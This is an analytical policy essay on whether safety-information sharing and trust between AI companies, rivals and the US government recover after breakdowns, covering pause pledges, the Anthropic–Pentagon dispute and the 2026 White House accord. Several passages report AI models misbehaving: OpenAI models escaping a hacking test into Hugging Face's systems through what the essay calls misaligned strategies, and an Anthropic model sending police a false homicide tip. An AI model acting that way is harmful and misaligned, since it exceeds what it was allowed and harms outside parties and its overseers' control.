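In May 2000, an organisation that financial firms used to share warnings learned of the ILOVEYOU computer virus hours before the US government did. The organisation didn't directly alert the relevant agencies, and the virus spread to an estimated 10% of the world's internet-connected devices, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. A company that reported a weakness at that time risked giving away trade secrets, attracting an antitrust inquiry or being sued by its shareholders, while most of the benefit went to others.

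Suppose that reporting a flaw harms a company by 5 units, through legal risk and embarrassment, and benefits each of its five rivals by 3. If all six companies report one flaw a year, each loses 5 units and gains 15. But a company that stops reporting avoids the loss and still gains 15 until the others notice.

Partners could take years to notice that a company is withholding safety information. Suppose an honest company finds something worth reporting in one quarter out of ten, and a dishonest one never reports anything. A partner who starts out 90% confident that a company is honest would still be 86% confident after a full year of silence. If honest companies found something in five quarters out of ten, confidence would fall to 36%. Rare problems are therefore the easiest to hide, and they may include the most dangerous ones.

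### Why American pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting scheme in 1975 and offered pilots limited immunity. Many still didn't want to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which could not punish pilots, to run the scheme, and NASA took over in April 1976. NASA removes names before passing on what it learns. The FAA waives penalties for most accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.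 The scheme now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

The FAA got the information without first winning the pilots' trust. This shows that sharing can grow quickly while distrust remains, if a third party holds the reports. The case doesn't test hysteresis, because there was no earlier period of plentiful reporting to return to.

AI companies could also report to a neutral body, but anonymity would protect them less than it protects pilots who report to NASA. Each pilot is one of hundreds of thousands, while a report about an unusually capable model might narrow the source to two or three companies.

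### New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships

In February 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. In response, the United States cancelled military exercises and cut off much of the intelligence it had been giving New Zealand. New Zealand wrote its ban on nuclear-armed ships into law in 1987. But it stayed in the signals intelligence network it shares with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

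The original dispute became much less important in 1992, when the United States finished removing nuclear weapons from its surface ships. The United States still wouldn't discuss the arms on individual ships, and New Zealand's law also barred nuclear-powered ships. The two countries grew closer after New Zealand sent special forces to Afghanistan in 2001. A leaked American diplomatic cable dates the return of full intelligence cooperation to August 2009, 17 years after the main practical obstacle disappeared.

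That long delay fits hysteresis, but the terms of the recovery don't. New Zealand kept its ban, so the United States resumed sharing without the concession it had wanted. Washington had cut off intelligence largely to punish New Zealand and discourage other allies from copying it, not because it feared leaks. A government that withholds intelligence as punishment can resume sharing as soon as it decides the punishment no longer serves a purpose, though Washington took decades to do so.

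### What AI companies have agreed to share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about the risks of advanced AI. The agreement is one of four main arrangements for sharing safety information.

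| Arrangement | What companies share | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Flaws in models, threats from attackers and worrying capabilities, with other members | Unclear, because the Forum hasn't published the text |
| British and American government institutes | Models, for testing before release | Whatever each company has voluntarily agreed |
| California law | "Critical safety incidents", with the state | Report within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
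| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, with the EU and national authorities | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The two government institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Like NASA in the pilots' scheme, neither can fine a company for what it finds. CNAS points out that the American centre depends on voluntary agreements, and that without them the government has a limited view of what companies are building. A June 2026 executive order also called for a voluntary framework for early access to the most capable models.

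### Late documents and late access

The known failures mostly concern documents and access, and companies have often repaired them within a year. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. *Politico* reported the following April that most of them had not yet given the British institute pre-release access. By June 2024 Anthropic had let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch, and in August Anthropic and OpenAI signed similar agreements with the American institute. By December the two institutes had jointly tested a model from each company and published the results.

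Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. It called the release experimental and published a short card three weeks later. In August, 60 British MPs accused the company of breaking its Seoul safety commitments. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it immediately published a model card and a separate safety report, and said it had given Britain's AI Security Institute early access.

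xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took about six weeks to publish a card for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model, but published a full one two days later with its more capable o3.

These cases are evidence against strong hysteresis, since sharing resumed quickly and on much the same terms. However, none of them involved a partner who had stopped cooperating. The British institute still wanted access after the companies had kept it waiting, and a company could repair the failure by publishing one document or handing over one model. We also know only about the visible failures, which companies probably repair fastest.

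### How long OpenAI and Anthropic took to report

In 2026 several companies found that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. In the most serious known case, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in July when they broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the technical report that OpenAI published in August. An internal team had seen models reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

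Anthropic's best-known case was much less harmful but took far longer to come to light. On 18 July, one of its models submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, and police marked the tip as spam.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Around the weekend of 11 July | 18 July |
| Company realised | Nearly a week later | More than two months later |
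| Company told those affected | After about ten days | 7 October, after 81 days |
| Company told the public | 21 July | 9 October |

The figures for OpenAI's delays come from press reports. *Hack de Hugging Face* (Rahmoune, 2026) gives the time OpenAI took to notice the intrusion, and *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) relays the time it took to tell the victim. *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026) shows that Hugging Face had by then already announced the intrusion without knowing the cause. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) collects the reports on when Anthropic found the false tip, and *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026) gives the date the company told the police.

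The Philadelphia police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", *Fortune* reported in October 2026. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew what had happened. If it found the tip more than two months after 18 July, it told the police within 19 days of finding it. A more trusting relationship would not have helped much, because Anthropic couldn't share information it hadn't noticed. California's deadline would not have helped much either, because it starts only when a company discovers an incident and mainly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

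OpenAI paused some work on its models and delayed releasing one called Astra, Sabin reports. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it explained in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its staff also met Philadelphia police officials, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

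The Hugging Face incident seems to have increased disclosure across the industry, at least for a time. Anthropic reported similar incidents of its own nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and Meta followed in August. OpenAI kept adding to a public page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, until September. It first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers didn't intend, to solve hard tasks. The disclosures may have come so close together because admitting to such an incident is less embarrassing when a rival has just done the same.

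But OpenAI's candour also brought it legal and political scrutiny. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Republican and Democratic senators separately demanded information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). One of them, the Republican Josh Hawley, sent 16 questions and called it reckless to continue testing after OpenAI had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). OpenAI had described both the alarm and the decision to continue in its own report.

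Lawmakers had good reason to ask, and OpenAI went on publishing after the first investigations began. Still, a company that finds a less visible incident next year will know that its critics' best evidence can come from its own detailed account. If companies become more guarded, we would expect them to disclose fewer incidents that no outsider has noticed. No outsider had noticed the false tip, but Anthropic reported it in October, after the investigations of OpenAI had started.

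### What happened when a legal shield lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to reduce that kind of risk for companies that share warnings about cyberattacks. It protects them from antitrust claims and many lawsuits, and exempts what they share from public disclosure laws. Congress let the act expire in autumn 2025 and then brought it back. The lapse and renewal are close to a natural experiment on hysteresis.

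Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the law's protections were not in force from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress has renewed them only for months at a time, and they are due to expire again on 11 December 2026.

Forecasts before the first lapse were dire, with one congressional staffer quoted by CNAS expecting the flow of information to fall by "maybe an 80 to 90 percent". There is no sign that such a drop happened. *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Data Protection Report, describes companies that kept sharing during the first lapse but had to reconsider the risks. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange warnings, said in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much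 change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

Daniel's view deserves some weight because it goes against his own campaign. He had co-written the CNAS article, which predicted that sharing would fall sharply without the law. But his members had joined a group whose purpose is to share information, so they were probably among the last companies to stop. And without public figures for how much was shared before, during and after the lapse, a moderate fall could have gone unnoticed.

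Sharing held up partly because much of the arrangement behind it didn't depend on the law. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025) reported that the Department of Homeland Security promised to keep its sharing platform running. The department had begun building that platform under other legal powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Many companies also had contracts with each other that stayed in force.

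Dixit's model of entry and exit suggests another reason. A company that has already signed an agreement and connected its systems loses little by waiting six weeks to see whether Congress acts. A company that hasn't joined would first have to pay the cost of doing both, so it should wait until the law is more certain. Daniel reported roughly this pattern, saying the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more.

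The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about hysteresis than it first appears. Existing members apparently never stopped sharing, so there was no recovery to measure. Newcomers may have held back even after the renewal, but Congress had replaced a ten-year guarantee with one that lasted a few months, so their caution could have been a reasonable response to a problem that remained. A proper test would need a long renewal and then a count of the new organisations that joined.

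Other changes would complicate even that test. Daniel noted that the government's cybersecurity agency had been issuing fewer alerts, which he blamed on cuts to staff and funding. Participation in the government's automated sharing programme had also fallen while the law was fully in force, from 304 outside participants in 2020 to 135 by late 2022. The Internet Governance Project's *Don't Renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026) takes those figures from official audits and argues that the law is obsolete. At the least, legal protection wasn't enough to keep many companies in the programme.

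The information sharing law has been harder to restore than the sharing itself. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups want a ten-year extension and that the House has included one in its defence bill. Senior Trump administration officials have also asked for a simple extension. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, won't accept an extension without new limits on officials who press social media companies to remove speech.

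Paul told Roll Call that he had been proposing his amendment for more than two years, so he wanted it before the law expired. His demand was therefore not a reaction to the expiry, although an extra condition for restoring an old arrangement looks like hysteresis. The expiry gave him leverage because supporters now needed new legislation, whereas before they had only to leave the law alone. A safety promise with an end date could become harder to renew in the same way, even if nobody had broken it.

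AI companies can't rely on this protection even while it lasts. The 2015 law doesn't mention AI, and Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share but should be updated. Bureaucracy Times reports that in November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, relayed experts' concern that uncertainty about liability is a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. A company that finds its model misbehaving in a test may therefore have to ask its lawyers whether it can warn others without risking liability.

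## Has trust between AI companies and the US government recovered from open conflict?

Trust between Anthropic and the Pentagon has not recovered since they fell out in February 2026 over limits on the military use of Claude, though some other parts of the government were working with Anthropic again within weeks. The wider relationship between AI companies and the government is harder to judge. In June the government began to intervene in the release of new models, so a company may cooperate because it is afraid to refuse.

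### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

Judge Rita Lin set out most of the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model.

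In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

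The table combines Lin's account with the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The June entry comes from MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
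| 3–4 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk and notifies it |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| 26 March | Lin suspends the government-wide ban and one designation |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a second designation |
| Early June | The Pentagon reaffirms its decision |
| 27 August | Lin rules the ban and the first designation unlawful |
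| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the second designation by 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The two courts could reach opposite results because the Pentagon had used two different laws. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond first, and had applied a law meant for saboteurs too broadly. But MeriTalk, a government technology news site, points out that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

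The second designation was based on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

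Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that this gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic was still shut out of Pentagon contracts at the start of December.

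### Who broke faith?

The government's case rests on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In his account, the risk grew as the company insisted on limits beyond those in the law, sought an "approval role" in operations, took the dispute to the press and questioned how the military had used Claude.

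Michael later said the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Commanders have good reason not to want to phone a supplier during an attack, even if the supplier means well.

Anthropic says it based its limits on what Claude could safely do. It considered the model too unreliable for autonomous weapons and thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Anthropic believes the government punished it for its terms and for defending them in public.

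Anthropic kept restrictions that the Pentagon had accepted for two years and then wanted to remove, so it did not break a promise to the Pentagon. Keeping them was also expensive. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of bans could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. This is much stronger evidence that the company keeps its word than a promise that costs nothing, and it came in the same week that Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment.

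Nevertheless, each side accuses the other of bad faith, which is an integrity violation, the harder kind to repair. Hegseth spoke of "betrayal" and "duplicity", while Anthropic alleged that the security concerns were a pretext.

The technical part of the dispute has narrowed. Anthropic gave Lin unrebutted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also test each new version before use. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but still feared that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral views into a future model before delivering it.

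Testing can't completely rule that out. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. But the same is true of every supplier's models, so the case against Anthropic in particular depends on its motives.

The government told Lin that the danger existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If the Pentagon really has this fear, its distrust would show hysteresis. Even if Anthropic accepted every term it refused in February, the Pentagon might still distrust it, because the refusal itself would have changed what the Pentagon believed about the company.

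The Pentagon's behaviour suggests that its distrust was less entrenched. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, which would be odd if he suspected the company of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Lin thought the record plausibly showed that the government would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing Anthropic.

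On that reading, the dispute resembles the American decision to cut off intelligence to New Zealand, which was mainly a punishment and could end whenever Washington chose. But the appeals court's majority accepted the security argument, so the government's motive is still disputed.

### The June interventions

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Duque, 2026, *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*). It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence. The legal site Just Security argues that Trump would have needed authority from Congress to create one lawfully.

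Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. One was Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the action as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both models returned on 1 July.

According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The article criticises the government for acting without a formal testing process or an agreed danger threshold. It adds that the earlier quarrel made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. One harm of lost trust is that people can mistake even a justified safety order for revenge.

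OpenAI's experience suggests that revenge was not the whole explanation. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, yet Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June the company confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted users. Still, OpenAI was treated less harshly than Anthropic, since it limited a launch in advance while Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using.

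### Is early access still voluntary?

Lawfare's October 2026 article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

The argument is persuasive about bargaining power. The Commerce Department has already taken one company's best models off the market, so a rival that is thinking of refusing early access can see the risk without an explicit threat.

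But two interventions in one month don't establish that every major release now needs permission. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. A normal licensing system would tell companies what standard they must meet and how to appeal. It is safer to conclude that the government can stop a release when it wants to, and that companies have to plan for this without knowing the rules.

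Publishing the framework would help settle the question. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but kept the text secret, and was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed description of dangerous capabilities could help attackers, but that would not explain withholding whether a company may decline to take part or what happens if it does.

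Secrecy also makes trust harder to rebuild on both sides. If a company hands over a model early, nobody outside can tell whether it did so willingly, so it gets little credit for cooperating. Companies can't easily see whether officials apply the rules consistently, so officials can't build a public record of keeping their commitments.

### Where cooperation continued

Within about a week of Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and roughly ten other agencies had stopped using Claude or begun to stop. NASA ended at least some of its access.

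The break did not last everywhere. On 7 April Anthropic announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, after briefing officials across several agencies. Ten days later, Amodei met senior White House officials for what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks. Lin's order cites news reports from around that time that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying Mythos. NASA had therefore returned to Anthropic after about seven weeks. The break was incomplete even within the Pentagon, since the NSA is part of it.

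These agencies' return is good evidence that cooperation can resume quickly, but weak evidence that trust has recovered. Lin had suspended the ban on 26 March, which removed the legal obstacle, and a model that can find software flaws is useful to a government whether or not it likes the supplier.

Safety testing seems to have survived too. Many other leading companies have joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. But the centre is part of the Commerce Department, which pulled Anthropic's models in June, so AI companies may become guarded about what they show the centre.

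Other companies kept working with the military. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close military relationships with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic, based on records obtained through a lawsuit. In September, AI companies signed a joint pledge at the White House.

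The damage to the rest of the industry is more likely to appear in what companies are willing to ask for. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. After the September ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that more kinds of conduct could now make a contractor a supply chain risk. A company that wants limits on military use may decide not to propose them, and relations with the government would then look better than they are.

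The conflict was milder in Britain, where the AI Security Institute kept working with the companies after they were late in giving it access. The institute wanted to test the models, not change the terms on which companies sold them, so the two sides had much less to disagree about.

### Has the pressure eased?

The three-part test gives a different answer for each relationship.

| Relationship | Did the pressure ease? | What returned | Time taken |
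|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | No | Reported use of Mythos at the NSA, but no general return to contracts | Still broken after nine months |
| Anthropic and civilian agencies | Yes, once a court suspended the ban | Some use, including at NASA | About seven weeks at NASA |
| Anthropic and the Commerce Department | Unclear | Both withdrawn models | 19 days |

The Pentagon case is not yet evidence for or against hysteresis. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision in June and defended it in court over the summer, and Anthropic is still fighting to keep its restrictions without being punished for them. Because they still disagree about the restrictions, we would expect the conflict to continue even if neither side resented the other.

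The civilian agencies are a limited counterexample to slow recovery. A court removed the pressure, so we don't know whether the administration would have relented by itself. There is also no public data on how many of the agencies that dropped Claude have gone back to it, or on whether they use it as much as before.

The withdrawn models returned fastest, but the Commerce Department did not act in response to a broken promise. We also don't know what, if anything, Anthropic agreed to in exchange.

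Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been making its decision more expensive to reverse. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Outside the military, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. As in Dixit's model, a customer that has paid to switch may not pay again to switch back, even if it would have stayed with Claude had the dispute never happened.

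A proper test would come if a later secretary of war dropped the demand for "all lawful uses". If the Pentagon then took Claude back on the terms of 2025, the dispute would have been long but reversible. If it stayed away, the reason could be distrust or switching costs. New military systems would help to separate the two, because they would have no existing AI model to replace. If the Pentagon considered Claude for new systems but kept the existing models in older ones, switching costs would be the likelier explanation. Excluding Claude from both, or demanding guarantees from Anthropic that it did not ask of other suppliers, would point to lasting distrust.

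## Are the AI companies' newer promises as strong as the ones they replaced?

The newer promises give outsiders more chance to check a company's safety work, but they don't oblige any company to stop. In the second half of 2026, the leading companies called for slower progress, signed an accord at the White House and set deadlines for carrying it out, but they did not restore the old unconditional promises to pause.

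### From pausing to "pacing"

By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pause commitments, according to *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Axios' summary of that month's AI Safety Index. The same month, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release.

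On 12 September Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents, just as badly behaved, could take over computers across the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

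1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can verify its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs the whole industry, and it needs help from governments because some agreements between competitors are "legally challenging". The third needs other countries, above all China.

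These conditions could make a slowdown much less likely. Suppose each of five rivals is 80% likely to accept a slowdown, and they decide independently. The chance that all five accept is about one in three. If China must also agree and is 50% likely to, the chance falls to about one in six. The true odds could be better, because a company is more likely to accept once others have.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require leading companies to let in outside evaluators. Musk suggested that rivals, including several Chinese companies, test each other's models before release. Both proposals concern testing, which could show that a slowdown was needed without causing one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht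 that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools, such as a requirement to fix the problems testers find.

Amodei's proposal also let training continue. He defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm that they are. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but added in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

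That is a promise to stop, and it doesn't depend on rivals. But it would be much harder to trigger than Anthropic's 2023 promise, which applied whenever the safeguards for a particular model weren't ready. A company can be a year behind on its safeguards and still believe that safe AI is possible. The new promise also doesn't include a test for whether its condition has been met, so only Anthropic could tell.

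### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
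- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems;
- an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

None of the four layers sets a danger threshold or requires a company to stop training a model or withhold it from release. In the text quoted by the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended". A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as the company designed them to.

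The accord is broader than the 2023 White House list in one respect. The White House promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company that was still catching up had few obligations. The accord covers training and deployment at any company with frontier models.

But the accord has only six signatories, all American. Sixteen companies eventually accepted the 2023 list, including Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, and the Seoul commitments included companies from China and France. The accord also doesn't firmly commit its signatories to the standards body, because they agreed only to meet regularly about standards and best practices.

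The table compares the main promises before and after the retreats.

| Promise | What triggers action | What follows | Depends on rivals? | Who checks | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | A model nears a danger threshold before safeguards are ready | Anthropic stops training or delays release | Only in an extreme emergency | Mainly Anthropic | No outside penalty |
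| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A company can't keep risks below its own threshold | It doesn't develop or deploy the model | No | Mainly the company | No outside penalty |
| Anthropic's policy, since February 2026 | Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, or every such rival is demonstrably safe | Anthropic delays if it can't make a strong safety case | Yes | Anthropic, with outside reviewers for some reports | Possible violation of California law |
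| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, September 2026 | None, because access is continuous | Evaluators verify commitments and report incidents | No | The evaluators | No penalty announced |
| Amodei's wider pacing plan, September 2026 | Companies and governments agree | Slower development | Yes | Embedded evaluators | Undecided |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Someone finds a problem with a model or its controls | The company fixes it | No | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | No penalty announced |

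After the retreats, companies were willing to promise inspections by evaluators whatever their rivals did, but would promise a slowdown only if others joined. The coordination model predicts this, because a company whose rivals don't take part gains 2 from a pledge, which is more than the 1 it loses by accepting evaluators but less than the 5 it loses by slowing down.

### Hysteresis, honesty or higher stakes?

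Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February and called for a slower pace in September, less than seven months later. That looks like a quick but partial recovery, even though the competitive pressure behind the retreat had not eased. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that when the companies signed the accord, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Competition alone could explain the weaker promises, so they are not yet evidence of hysteresis.

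Higher stakes are a good explanation for why companies started talking about slowing down again. Amodei cited the Hugging Face incident and asked every leading company to act as if it had happened to them. But higher stakes don't explain why the promises became conditional, because Anthropic had already widened its exception for careless rivals in October 2024 and ended its pause commitment five months before the incident.

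If anything, greater danger should have made an unconditional promise more attractive. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too primitive for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He thinks researchers could make good use of an extra year or two with today's models. So by his own account, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause as pausing became more useful. He would answer that a company that pauses alone still loses the lead to another, which is the collective action argument again.

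The conditions on the newer promises probably show more accurately what companies would have done all along. Anthropic gave up little by committing to pause in 2023, when its models were far from the thresholds, and it stated its terms more carefully as it came closer to having to pause. The newer statements may predict Anthropic's behaviour better, but they promise less than the 2023 policy, which made an exception only for an extreme emergency.

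The new demand for verification could be a lasting effect of earlier failures. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, whereas in 2023 Anthropic offered to pause without first asking to inspect its rivals. Kennedy similarly demanded inspections after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. But a company that slows down in exchange for a rival doing the same has good reason to want checks even if nobody has ever broken a pledge.

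We could tell these explanations apart if Anthropic's conditions were met, that is, if Congress required embedded evaluators everywhere and the American companies agreed on a pace. If Anthropic then slowed down, its conditions would have been sincere and sufficient. If it instead asked for further guarantees because of how earlier pledges had ended, that would be much better evidence of hysteresis.

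### Do people believe the new promises?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Two signatories, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, were more cautious and called it "a start". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that no one announced a way to enforce it.

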